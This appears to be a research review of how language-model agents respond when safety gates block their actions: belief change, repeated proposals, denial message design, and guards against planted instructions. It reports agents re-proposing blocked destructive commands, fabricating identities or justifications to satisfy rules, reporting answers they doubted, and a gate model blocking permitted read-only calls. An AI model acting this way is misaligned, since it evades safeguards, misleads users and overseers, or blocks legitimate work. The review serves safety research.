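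The case for expecting language models to go wrong here has four premises:

1. Much of the text that models learn from records people acting on knowledge that the text leaves out, so in that text an action is evidence of the knowledge behind it.
2. A model trained only to predict such text will read its own actions in the same way.
3. Informative observations can correct the resulting error, but uninformative ones cannot.
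4. After a bare denial, the transcript contains the model's proposal and almost nothing about the environment.

After a block, such a model will therefore be too confident in whatever would have made its proposal sensible, and will tend to propose it again. Ortega and colleagues support the first three premises. They expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden facts, and large when they are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more.

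Small models behave roughly as the conclusion predicts. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a failed call and its error message entered the transcript, the probability of choosing that call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgment that gave no outcome. This resembles a bare denial, except that a denial also indicates that the call did not run. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Gumaan attributes this to models copying text from their context, which requires no belief about the world. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about repetition better than it supports the explanation in terms of self-delusion. Within a model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model, and today's leading agents are far larger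 than the models tested.

The main objection is to the second premise. After training a model to predict text, companies train it further on its own actions, often in harnesses that return errors and denials, so a deployed model may well have learned what a denial means. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates self-delusion in the limit, and show improvement in simple games. Reasoning seems to help with a related problem, in which a model's earlier errors lead it to make more. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that this effect, studied in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did not depend on model size but disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Pakhomov and colleagues' results also support the objection, since most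 of the eight models they tested responded strongly to the outcome reported in a tool's reply.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The study showed models a false claim either in their own reasoning or, word for word, in a message from elsewhere. Models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from elsewhere, and the effect was significant in 10 of 12 settings. An agent avoiding self-delusion should discount its own words, and these models did not. But they often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and they included older systems such as GPT-4o, so the result is only weak evidence about what current agents believe after a denial.

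The objection is probably right about the crudest errors. A model can easily learn in training that a blocked deletion leaves the directory in place, because the next directory listing shows it. It is harder to teach how far a block should lower an estimate of 0.7. The right amount depends on the gate, which differs between products. Feedback on whether the blocked deletion would have been harmful is missing during training too, unless the developer supplies it.

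## Measuring how blocked actions change an agent's beliefs

How much a denial should change an agent's beliefs depends on the gate that issued it. Yi and Song made the most direct attempt to measure how much denials actually change them. They asked a model to report its beliefs under a gated harness and an ungated one, and scored how much the reports differed. The differences were large, but most of the score may reflect wording, and the study has no baseline for how much two reports from the same harness differ.

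### Six harnesses and one model

Yi and Song formally define a harness as the observations, actions, gating, repair and logging described earlier, plus a verifier that checks the agent's steps. Their experiments use the raw harness and five others that each interfere in a particular way.

| Harness | What it does |
|---|---|
| Raw | Shows the full output and lets every action through |
| Structured | Replaces terminal output with parsed error traces and a summary of the current state |
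| Risk-gated | Blocks high-risk actions before they run and records the block |
| Repair-heavy | Retries, patches or rolls back after a failure, and shows mainly the repaired state |
| Verification-selective | Runs strong checks on some states and marks the rest as weakly verified or unverified |
| Cost-aware | Skips expensive checks when the budget runs low |

Each comparison pairs the raw harness with one of the others and keeps everything else the same, including the random seed and the prompt that asks for the report. Yi and Song don't name the model, which is a gap because harness effects can differ a lot between models, as they did in the Terminal-Bench scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

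### The belief rollout

The method, called a belief rollout, asks for a chain of reports:

1. The model reads the task and the record that the harness shows it, and writes a belief report that includes a recommended next action.
2. The harness applies its gate to that recommendation and notes whether the gate would block it.
3. The model reads its last report and the harness's updated record, and forecasts what its beliefs will be one step later.
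4. The cycle repeats until the model has made K updates. K is called the horizon.

The score compares the last report from each harness.

No harness runs new actions during these steps, so if the model recommends `rm -rf cache_old` under the raw harness, no files are deleted and the model gets no exit code. In its next report, the model states what it expects to be true after the deletion, or after a block if it is under the gated harness.

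The method is safe and takes few resources because an experimenter can ask about a destructive command without running it. Although a rollout can show how a model expects a block to affect a task, it can't show how the model would update on a real result, so the rollout doesn't directly compare evidence from a block with evidence from a result.

### Scoring the difference between two reports

Yi and Song compute five distances between the two final reports. Each runs from 0 (the same) to 1 (as different as possible), and the overall divergence is their weighted sum.

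| Distance | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| State, $D_{\text{cat}}$ | Progress on a five-level scale, and risk and recoverability on three-level scales | 0.30 |
| Failure mode, $D_{\text{fail}}$ | Whether both reports choose the same label, from eight types of failure or none | 0.15 |
| Constraints, $D_{\text{set}}$ | How far the lists of known, satisfied and violated constraints overlap | 0.25 |
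| Forecasts, $D_{\text{num}}$ | Seven numbers, including uncertainty, chance of success and expected cost | 0.25 |
| Action, $D_{\text{act}}$ | Whether the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of the recommended action match | 0.05 |

Suppose that in the disk-space task the two reports differ by one level of progress and one level of risk, and agree on recoverability. The state distance is then $(1/4 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.25$. One report gives the failure as a crashed job and the other as a policy block, so the failure distance is 1. Each lists two known constraints and no others, and they share only "free 20 GB." That makes one shared constraint out of three distinct ones, for a distance of $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$. If the forecasts differ by 0.10 on average and the recommended actions differ, the overall divergence is

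$$0.30(0.25) + 0.15(1) + 0.25(0.67) + 0.25(0.10) + 0.05(1) \approx 0.47$$

Now suppose one report has "free up 20 GB" instead. The scoring ignores capitalization and extra spaces but otherwise counts only exact matches, so the two lists no longer share any entries. The constraint distance goes to 1 and the overall divergence to 0.55, although no belief has changed.

Yi and Song also split the total into two parts. "Arrival" combines constraints and action, which they expect to differ as soon as the harness changes. "Growth" combines the state, the failure mode and the forecasts, which can keep moving as the rollout goes on. Each part is rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

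$$D_{\text{arrival}} = \frac{0.25\,D_{\text{set}} + 0.05\,D_{\text{act}}}{0.30}, \qquad D_{\text{growth}} = \frac{0.30\,D_{\text{cat}} + 0.15\,D_{\text{fail}} + 0.25\,D_{\text{num}}}{0.70}$$

The overall divergence is therefore $0.30\,D_{\text{arrival}} + 0.70\,D_{\text{growth}}$. For the risk-gated harness at K=5, $D_{\text{arrival}}$ is 0.999 and $D_{\text{growth}}$ is 0.154, so the overall divergence is $0.30 \times 0.999 + 0.70 \times 0.154 \approx 0.408$, which matches the published total.

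### Results for the risk-gated harness

The main study used eight small coding tasks, including an off-by-one error, an import cycle and a trap that invites a destructive action. With six harnesses, four horizons and three seeds, that makes 576 rollouts, or 24 pairs for each comparison at each horizon. Yi and Song later ran the same kind of comparison again, with horizons of up to 20 steps. For the risk-gated harness against the raw one, the averages were:

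| Horizon K | Overall | Arrival | Growth | Overall in the later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.995 | 0.142 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.990 | 0.179 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.999 | 0.154 | 0.365 |
| 8 | 0.411 | 1.000 | 0.158 | 0.454 |

On the task with the trap, the model predicted under the raw harness that the destructive action itself would cause the failure. Under the gated harness, it predicted that the failure would be a policy violation, and its forecast of success also changed.

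Yi and Song then used two public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python repositories, the share of pairs with different failure labels rose from 0.400 at K=3 to 0.800 at K=5. On Terminal-Bench, overall divergence for the gated harness was 0.367 at K=1, 0.363 at K=5 and 0.342 at K=8, so beliefs showed no sign of diverging further as K increased.

### How much of the score is wording

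Constraint and action distances are close to their maximum from the start. Averaged over the five comparisons in the later run, the constraint distance was 0.993 at K=1 and the action distance was 1.000 at every horizon. Arrival therefore adds about 0.30 to every overall score in the coding study, almost three quarters of the 0.408.

Yi and Song acknowledge this floor and prove that the overall divergence is at least 0.25 when two reports share no constraints. They treat the floor as an effect of the interface, and part of it probably is, because the prompts describe the harness and a model can therefore list a gate among its constraints before the gate has blocked anything. But exact string matching would also give high distances between two reports that express the same constraints in different words. An action distance of 1.000 at seven horizons looks more like free text that never matches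 than like an agent that always changes its plan.

The obvious check is to run the raw harness twice with different seeds and score the two final reports against each other. Yi and Song don't report this comparison. They prove that a harness has zero divergence from itself, but this holds only if both sides use the same report. Matching the seeds across harnesses doesn't solve the problem either, because a seed reproduces a model's random choices only when the prompt is the same. Once the prompts differ, the choices can diverge as much as they would with different seeds.

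Other researchers have used controls of this kind. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents on a grid task, inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning and checked whether its preferred move changed. A neutral sentence that named no move still changed the preference 9.6% of the time, so a sentence with real content has to change it more often than that to show an effect. Pakhomov and colleagues gave models a note that corrected an earlier error. The models then got 66% of the remaining targets right, compared with 51% after an empty note matched for length and position.

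The later run gives a rough idea of the noise in Yi and Song's scores. For the risk-gated harness, the two runs differ by 0.030 to 0.043 at each of the four shared horizons. In the main study, the scores across those horizons span only 0.024, so they vary no more with horizon than they do between runs.

Forecasts are a possible exception. Their average distance rose from 0.044 at K=1 to 0.136 at K=16, then fell to 0.126 at K=20. This looks like a real trend, but the average covers all five harnesses, and random differences between two chains of forecasts could also build up over 16 steps. Comparing two raw rollouts would show how much those random differences build up.

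### A difference between reports is not an error

Even a clean measurement of divergence would not show that a gate had misled the model, because the score would count appropriate differences as well as mistakes. After a block, "policy block" is the correct failure label. A well-calibrated agent's estimate might also move above 0.99 if it saw the deletion succeed, but to 0.44 if it saw the deletion blocked.

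An experimenter has to compare beliefs with the truth to find mistakes, but Yi and Song compared a model's early forecasts only with its later ones. They tested how well the chance of failure given in the first report predicted whether the last report, at K=5, named a failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.957 for the risk-gated harness, 0.519 for the structured one and 0.174 for the cost-aware one. The model's forecasts were consistent under the gate, but they could have been consistently wrong. Yi and Song call these results exploratory and don't claim that they measure accuracy.

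### The gate compared with the other harnesses

In the coding study, the risk-gated harness doesn't stand out from harnesses that only reformat output or skip checks, although it should if blocked actions had a distinctive effect on beliefs. At K=5, its growth score of 0.154 is in the middle of the five, below 0.257 for the structured harness and 0.164 for the cost-aware one. At K=1, it has the lowest growth score. The structured harness stands out instead, with the highest overall divergence at K=5 and K=8 in both runs.

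One reason may be that the gate rarely blocked anything. Most coding bugs can be fixed without a dangerous command, and the trap is the only task Yi and Song describe that is designed to provoke one. When the gate blocks nothing, the comparison measures the effect of telling the agent about a gate.

A larger run on Terminal-Bench gives a better test because it sorted 45 tasks into three groups of 15. For the risk-gated harness, average divergence was 0.591 on tasks whose natural next step is a destructive command, 0.514 on tasks about recovering from timeouts, and 0.495 on tasks where checking is resource-intensive. Every harness had its highest divergence on the destructive-command tasks, but the risk-gated harness rose the most, by about 0.087 over its average on the other two groups. The repair-heavy harness rose by about 0.072 and the others by about 0.04. This is the study's best sign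 that blocking itself increases divergence, but the difference is small, and the risk-gated harness still ranks third of five in divergence on the destructive-command tasks.

### The failure labels on SWE-bench

The rise from 0.400 to 0.800 is the most striking result for gating, but it rests on very few cases. The first SWE-bench experiment had 60 runs across three harnesses and two horizons, or ten pairs per comparison, so the rise is from four pairs in ten to eight in ten. In the best case, four pairs switched from agreeing to disagreeing and none switched back. By a simple sign test, a change that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

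Labels can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the harness. If a model is equally likely to give either of two failure labels, two independent rollouts will disagree half the time. In the main coding study at K=5, labels from the gated and raw harnesses differed in 11 of 24 pairs (0.458), and labels from the structured and raw harnesses differed in 17 of 24.

Another problem is that the scores differ widely between Yi and Song's two SWE-bench experiments. The gated harness has an overall divergence of 0.383 at K=5 in the first experiment, while the second, with 612 runs, has averages of 0.616 to 0.641 over K=3 and K=5. Since arrival can contribute at most 0.30 to the overall score, a score of 0.641 requires a growth score of at least 0.487, about three times the 0.154 in the coding study.

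Different tasks could explain some of this, but a discrepancy also appears within the coding benchmark. In an analysis of 840 pairs of individual steps, three quarters of the growth scores are at least 0.472, so the overall average must be at least 0.35. In the main study, however, the average growth score never exceeds 0.257 for any harness at any horizon. Step-level scores could be higher than final ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two analyses used different data or a different scoring rule. Comparisons within one table are probably sound, but it isn't safe to compare the sizes of scores across tables.

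### From beliefs to recommended actions

Yi and Song used the 840 pairs to test whether differences in belief carry over to what the agent would do next. They sorted each recommended action by keyword into one of six categories: inspecting, running checks, editing, searching, retrying or rolling back, and stopping or deferring. The raw harness and another harness led to different categories in 28.0% of pairs in the quarter with the lowest growth scores and 59.5% in the quarter with the highest.

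Six broad categories are a better measure than the first eight tokens because two phrasings of the same step will usually fall in the same category. The growth score also leaves out the recommended action, so its calculation doesn't create the correlation between them. But the beliefs and the recommendation come from the same report. If a rollout diverges by chance, all its fields may diverge together, which would produce the correlation without any effect of the harness. The analysis covers all five harnesses, whose rates of different actions ranged from 0.321 for the repair-heavy one to 0.601 for the structured one.

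Yi and Song ran the risk-gated harness on the 15 risky-command tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three seeds each and a horizon of eight. In the 45 rollouts, the gate blocked 60 high-risk steps. After 42 of the 60 (70%), the model proposed a risky action of the same class within the next three steps. Yi and Song conclude that a gate can stop an action without removing the model's tendency to take it.

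After a block, the model made another high-risk proposal in 42 of 60 cases (70%). The block may have influenced that rate, but there is no ungated rate to compare it with. The tasks are in this group because their natural next step is a command such as `rm`, `chmod` or a forced `git push`. Nothing runs during a rollout, so the task still needs that step after a block. Under the raw harness, which has no gate, the model might also follow one high-risk proposal with another 70% of the time, in which case the block made no difference. If the raw rate were 90%, the block would have discouraged the model from trying again, and if it were 40%, the block would have encouraged it. The observed rate is compatible with all three possibilities.

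The counts give a crude baseline. Sixty blocks in 45 rollouts of eight steps each is one block for every six steps. If risky proposals came at random at that rate, another would follow a block within three steps about 42% of the time. The observed 70% is well above this, so the proposals cluster. However, they would cluster even without any influence from the gate if some tasks called for many more risky commands than others.

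The 60 blocks are also far from 60 independent cases. If the gate blocks the repeated proposals too, the last block in each rollout has no blocked proposal after it. Only 18 of the 60 blocks had no follow-up, so the blocks would come from about 18 rollouts at most, or slightly more if some repeats came in a final report, whose recommendation never reaches the gate. A same-class proposal can also be sensible, such as deleting a single old log file after the gate has denied the deletion of a whole directory.

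### Lemma 2 and Theorem 1

Yi and Song offer two mathematical results about censoring. Lemma 2 concerns a step where the gated harness blocks an action that the raw harness would let through. Let $F$ be the failure label in the next report. The lemma holds that

$$P(F \mid \text{let through}) \neq P(F \mid \text{blocked}) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Pr(F_{\text{raw}} \neq F_{\text{gated}}) > 0$$

The lemma means that if a block changes how likely the model is to choose each label, the two labels must sometimes differ. This follows almost immediately, because two labels that always agreed would have the same probabilities. The lemma assumes that blocks change those probabilities and doesn't show it. The converse is false, because two independent draws from the same probabilities will sometimes differ. Observing a disagreement therefore isn't enough to show that the block had an effect.

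Theorem 1 is about what happens as the horizon gets longer. Its conclusion is that growth divergence between the raw and the gated harness never falls, on average, from one horizon to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{growth}}(K+1)] \geq \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{growth}}(K)]$$

The theorem "Censoring-Induced Growth Monotonicity" has as one of its assumptions that the expected change in the weighted growth distances is never negative. These weighted distances are $D_{\text{growth}}$ multiplied by 0.70, so the assumption and the conclusion are the same inequality up to a constant, and the proof consists of dividing by 0.70. Yi and Song acknowledge that censoring alone doesn't guarantee growth and that the theorem needs this extra condition. But a reader who sees only the theorem's name could easily take it for evidence that the effects of a block build up over time.

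The data don't support the condition either. Average growth for the risk-gated harness fell from 0.179 at K=3 to 0.154 at K=5. In the later run, overall divergence also fell between K=3 and K=5, from 0.453 to 0.365. These drops may be noise, but there is no sign of a steady rise.

### Confidence after a warning

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) covers a related situation and includes the baseline that Yi and Song's study lacks. It examines calls that run but return a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. In the main test, an agent queries a catalog of 400 records to find how many match two or three conditions. The researchers rigged the catalog so that it might, for example, ignore one condition and return too high a count.

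The harness can detect an ignored filter with extra queries. Suppose 120 records are large, and the agent asks how many are large and red. The catalog ignores "red" and returns 120. The harness then asks how many are large and not red, and gets 120 again. The two counts should add up to 120, but they add up to 240, so the catalog can't have answered both queries as asked.

When the harness passed on a warning of this kind, the agents' stated confidence was 0.43 on average, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault. The warning clearly changed what they reported believing. It should have changed it more, because a failed check of this kind proves that the catalog didn't answer the request. And in 64.4% of the warned runs the agent gave the suspect count as its answer anyway. Dip and colleagues compared several ways for a harness to handle a failed check, using seven open-weight models:

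| What the harness did | Wrong answers (average) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warned the agent, with a prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

When the prompt urged caution without an accompanying check, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. The agents therefore needed both the evidence and permission to act on it. Many of them seem to have doubted the number but reported it anyway because the task asked for one.

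Belief reports can be a poor guide to what an agent will tell the user. After a denial, an agent might state that it doesn't know whether `cache_old` is safe to delete, and still tell the user that the directory is junk because the user asked for an answer. Inferring beliefs from behavior is also risky. An evaluator who saw only the final counts would conclude that the agents had ignored the warnings, even though their confidence had fallen by more than half.

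Withholding the count is the closest match to a safety gate, since the agent learns that there is no usable result. But the low error rate in that condition, 1.7%, is partly due to the harness, which rejects an unverified count twice and then records the answer as undetermined, whatever the agent would have preferred. The rate is therefore good evidence that withholding works as a safeguard, but weak evidence about what agents believe when a result is missing. The call had also run in every condition and only read data, so the agents had no reason to consider what it might have damaged.

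### Denied calls and silently dropped calls

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines how models assert values that their tools never returned. It separates signaled failures, such as a timeout or an error code, from unsignaled ones, where the reply has a status that looks like success but contains nothing usable. This distinction accounted for almost all the variation in the study. A denial message signals that something went wrong, so invented results should be rare after one. False beliefs should be much more common when a gate silently drops a call, because the agent gets no signal.

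*RECEIPT* (2026), a study of agents that operate web services, defines two terms that apply to the second case. A "false return" is a call that returns status 0, the usual code for success, although the program never performed the requested action. A "false success" is an agent's claim to have finished when a check shows it has not. If a harness dropped `rm -rf cache_old` and still returned "Exit code 0," that would be a false return. If the agent then told the user the space was free, that would be a false success. Counting false successes is a way to measure mistaken beliefs without asking the agent what it believes.

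*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in agents, includes cases where the last action left the environment unchanged, and it grades the agent's reasoning as well as its behavior. An agent scores 2 if its reasoning recognizes that nothing changed and it adapts, 1 if only its behavior fits, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. The same scale could be applied to blocked calls. Its weakness is that the grader must judge what the agent understood. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language models that sorted agents' behavior into categories agreed only moderately (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they compared the agent's answer with the known truth, agreement was 0.91.

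In that study, between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently giving a made-up answer. The agents had typically accepted the bad data when they first read it, before any retry. An experimenter who asks what an agent believes only at the end of a run will therefore struggle to tell how the belief arose.

Pakhomov and colleagues came closest to testing a silently dropped call when they gave models replies reporting that a database write had succeeded, although the write was absent. They measured whether the models completed the task, but not what the models believed. Their method of freezing an agent just after a call could be extended to measure both. From the same frozen step, an experimenter could return a success message, a denial or nothing, immediately ask the agent what it believes happened, and check the answer against the database. Running several continuations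 with the same reply would supply the missing noise floor by showing how much the results vary by chance.

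## What agents do after a block

After a gate blocks a call, the agent can continue in five ways, shown here for the disk-space task.

| Continuation | In the disk-space task | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | Propose `rm -rf cache_old` again | The gate crashed, or its decisions vary |
| Meet the missing condition | Get the user's confirmation, then propose the deletion again | The gate allows the action under some condition |
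| Find a permitted alternative | Compress old logs | The goal doesn't depend on the blocked action |
| Abandon the goal | Report that the disk is still full | No permitted route exists |
| Ask a person | Ask whether anything reads from `cache_old` | Someone who knows is available |

An agent's responses to a block can overlap, since asking the user is often how an agent meets a missing condition. They are also easy to confuse in a log. If an agent produces the blocked effect through a call that the gate fails to recognize, the log will contain a block followed by a success, just as it would if the agent had used a permitted alternative. Recovery means reaching the goal in a permitted way, so an evaluator has to check what the later call did.

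### Whether blocks cause failure

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In this benchmark, an agent helps simulated airline and retail customers by changing records in a database. In two thirds of the episodes, the same model also acted as the gate under a different prompt. When the gate rejected a call, the agent received a critique and could try again. One version of the gate had the benchmark's policy rules in its prompt, and the other had only general guidance.

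Sah and colleagues define the recovery rate as how often an episode with a rejection still ended in success. For what they call policy rejections, it ranged from 6.0% to 26.2% across models, domains and gates. The figures for safety rejections rest on very few cases, such as 0 of 3 for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. They conclude that agents struggle to recover even when the critique identifies the violation.

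The low rates don't show that blocks caused the failures, because these models failed most tasks anyway. For the gate with the policy rules, the success rates were:

| Model and domain | No gate | Gated, all episodes | Gated, after a policy rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
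| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 6.1% |

GLM-4-9B succeeded in only 4.9% of retail episodes with no gate, so its 6.1% success rate after policy rejections does not by itself indicate a severe failure to recover. The pattern is the same with the other gate. The success rate after a rejection is never more than about 4 percentage points below the average for all gated episodes.

A breakdown of the 1,980 gated episodes supports the same conclusion. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with no rejections or errors and 18.7% of those with only rejections. The success rate was lower, at 13.1%, in episodes with only environment errors, such as invalid tool calls, and 7.7% in episodes with both. These comparisons are not randomized. Harder tasks may attract more rejections, which would make blocks look more damaging than they are, while episodes that fail early leave less time for rejections,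 which would make blocks look less damaging. But the 2.6-point difference between episodes with only rejections and those with neither rejections nor errors makes it unlikely that blocks were the main cause of failure.

Success is also a weaker standard than recovery. τ-bench checks only whether the database ends in the right state, so an agent can succeed after breaking a rule. Under the gate with the policy rules, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 21.5% of retail episodes, but it succeeded without a violation in only 0.6%. Most of its retail violations were invented identifiers. In one ungated episode, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" it had made up, and the environment accepted the lookup as identification. Agents therefore probably recovered by permitted means much less often than 6% to 26% of the time, largely because they rarely completed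 any task within the rules.

After three rejections in one turn, the harness runs the last proposed action anyway. This could have inflated the success rate, but it made almost no difference because only 28 episodes reached that limit and only one of them succeeded.

### What the gate blocked

Whether an agent recovers after a block seems to depend heavily on whether the block was correct. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested AttriGuard, a gate that guards against planted instructions by checking whether an agent would still propose a call if outside text had less influence over the agent. They ran 14 tasks with the gate on and off, for a total of 420 runs. In a third of the runs, outside text contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request.

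In those runs, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals of the planted action, which the user had not authorized. After 12 of those blocks, the agent went on to achieve what the user wanted. AttriGuard also blocked nine proposals that matched the user's request, and all nine runs ended without the authorized outcome.

These counts are small, and they are not independent because each task ran five times per condition. The nine false blocks could come from as few as two tasks. The direction is easy to explain, though. An agent can still delete `cache_old` after a gate stops it from deleting the user's photos. But if the gate blocks the deletion of `cache_old` and nothing else on the disk is large enough, the agent cannot do the task unless someone changes the gate's decision.

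The totals fit this explanation. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, the authorized outcome occurred in 38 of 70 runs without the gate and 47 of 70 with it. With the gate, it fell from 60 to 52 when the text agreed with the user, and from 41 to 35 when no text was added. The gain under conflict is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 11.4 percentage points to a gain of 38.6. But the gate's effect differed between conflicting and agreeing text, with an interval that excluded zero. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that the gate would hurt the user more under conflict.

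The tested version of AttriGuard had a flaw that could leave a later call unchecked after an intervention. In gated runs, 18 of the 168 consequential calls went through unchecked, and 15 of those 18 did what the user had authorized. Some of the 12 recoveries may therefore have gone through unchecked, and a working gate might have blocked a few of them. Ahad and colleagues have disclosed the flaw, and a local patch restored the check.

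### Repeating the call

Agents that receive a bare denial often try again. *LEANGUARD* tested this on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. After bare denials, Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or almost two attempts per action. This fits Yi and Song's finding that a model soon proposed another risky action after 42 of 60 blocks.

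Repetition was much rarer in Sah and colleagues' study, where every rejection came with a critique. More than 95% of the 2,414 rejection streaks were one rejection long, so the gate nearly always accepted the agent's next proposal. The accepted proposals weren't necessarily good, because the gate was a small language model that sometimes rejected permitted calls and may also have accepted calls similar to ones it had rejected. When an agent got stuck, the gate gave the same reason for all three rejections, which suggests that a fourth or fifth attempt would not have helped.

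The paper also states that in nearly 85% of interventions the agent entered a loop or stalled until the turn limit. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own count of streaks, unless "stalled" includes any agent that moved on and later failed. If it does, the figure mostly measures how often these models fail.

A wrong explanation for a block may not stop an agent from repeating the call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model Gemma 4 had to book a flight under DynaGuard, a gate that uses a language model as its judge. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including read-only flight searches, because the agent had not obtained the user's confirmation. The manual required confirmation only for certain actions, and the agent had no way to satisfy the judge. It cycled through the same three calls until it ran out of steps. The judge was shown only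 the calls that had run, so it had no record of the growing number of blocks.

### A bare denial against a rule and a hint

*LEANGUARD* comes closest to directly testing what a denial message should include, because it keeps the gate the same and changes the message. The agent received either a bare denial or a denial with the rule it had violated, the evidence for the decision, and a plain-language hint, such as an instruction to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Each model attempted 278 tasks per condition.

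| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked calls per denied action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Denied actions that later ran | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Task success | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Blocked calls fell because agents repeated denied actions less often and proposed fewer distinct actions that the gate would deny. The second change alone would have cut blocked calls to about 834, which accounts for more than half of the drop. Agents may have applied a rule from one denial to later calls. Chance may also have contributed, because the two conditions used separate runs that could diverge before any denial.

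In this study, a recovered action is one that the gate first denied and later allowed, after the agent had met the missing requirement. The share of denied actions that were recovered rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.02). Many denied actions should never run, so a low recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents responded badly. Across both conditions, the gate stopped 313 calls that policy prohibited outright and 268 that acted on something the customer didn't own. Another 551 were invalid, nearly all because agents tried to use tools that belonged to the customer's device. By contrast, 338 calls would have changed a record without the customer's confirmation, which an agent can often get by asking.

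The effect on task success is less certain. Bare denials significantly lowered the success rate, from 72.7% without a gate to 68.9%. The rule and hint made up about half of that loss, but the 2-point gain over bare denials, about 28 more successful tasks out of 1,390, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Even if each of the 14 extra recovered actions had turned a failed task into a success, they would explain only half of the 28. The rest could come from permitted alternatives, which the recovery count leaves out, or from chance.

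With the fuller message, the largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, recovered 10 actions instead of 3, but its task success fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Luck clearly contributed to that drop. Of the 43 tasks the model solved only in the bare-denial condition, 35 involved no denials in the fuller-message condition, so the wording of denials can't explain those failures. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, recovered five actions under each message and repeated itself equally often under both. A hint probably helps only if the model is capable enough to act on it.

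A fuller message might also help an agent appear to meet a condition it hasn't met. Anand and colleagues saw ungated agents do this on a travel task in which business class required an urgent reason. After the booking tool rejected the request and named the requirement, the agents often invented an urgent reason. *LEANGUARD* takes confirmations from a separate record, so an agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming that the customer agreed. The record was sometimes wrong because the language model simulating the confirmation screen made mistakes.

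### Suggesting a permitted call

MENTOR's denials include a specific call that the gate would allow. Suppose a company's travel manual requires a distance check before booking a train, and an agent tries to book without one. MENTOR returns the relevant sentence from the manual and the exact distance check to run first. If only an argument is wrong, it suggests the same call with a corrected value, such as economy instead of business class.

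Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks an agent completed correctly in all five attempts, which is stricter than an average success rate. On a set of workplace IT tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% without a gate, 72% with MENTOR, and 28% to 62% with three other gates. With MENTOR, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 55% to 64%. Haiku's gain on retail tasks was less clear, from 23% to 26%.

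With the other gates, a block without guidance can end in an abandoned task. On the business-class task, a gate called AgentSpec correctly blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't tell the agent what to do instead. Five runs ended with no flight, although the manual allowed an economy booking.

MENTOR's gains can't all be credited to its denials, because it also reminds the agent of unfinished duties after allowed calls and, up to a limit, stops the agent from ending the task while any remain. The gates in the comparison also differ in their rules and accuracy, not just their messages. Weaker models made less use of the advice. For Llama 3.1, text feedback sometimes had little effect, and a version of MENTOR that prevented the model from writing forbidden calls worked better.

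*LEANGUARD* estimates roughly how often a simple correction exists. After the experiments, the researchers searched for a small, permitted edit to each denied call. Of 1,613 policy denials, 252 were due to argument values, and the search found a valid edit for 88 of those, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The other denials needed something different, such as an earlier step, the customer's approval, or no call at all. The agents never saw these edits, but in 22 cases an agent later made the corrected call unaided, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This doesn't prove that supplying the edit would have helped in the other 66 cases, since agents that find the correction themselves may be doing better on the task in general.

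AgentVisor, another gate against planted instructions, returns a structured exception with five fields: the kind of violation, the rule, the reason, the constraints on a retry, and the part of the user's goal that is still allowed. The agent then revises its call once, and the revised call runs. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with a version that only blocked. When the attack was in content the agent read, agents completed 66.7% of the users' tasks with the exception and 13.3% with blocking alone. When the attack was in the request itself, the figures were 85.6% and 0%.

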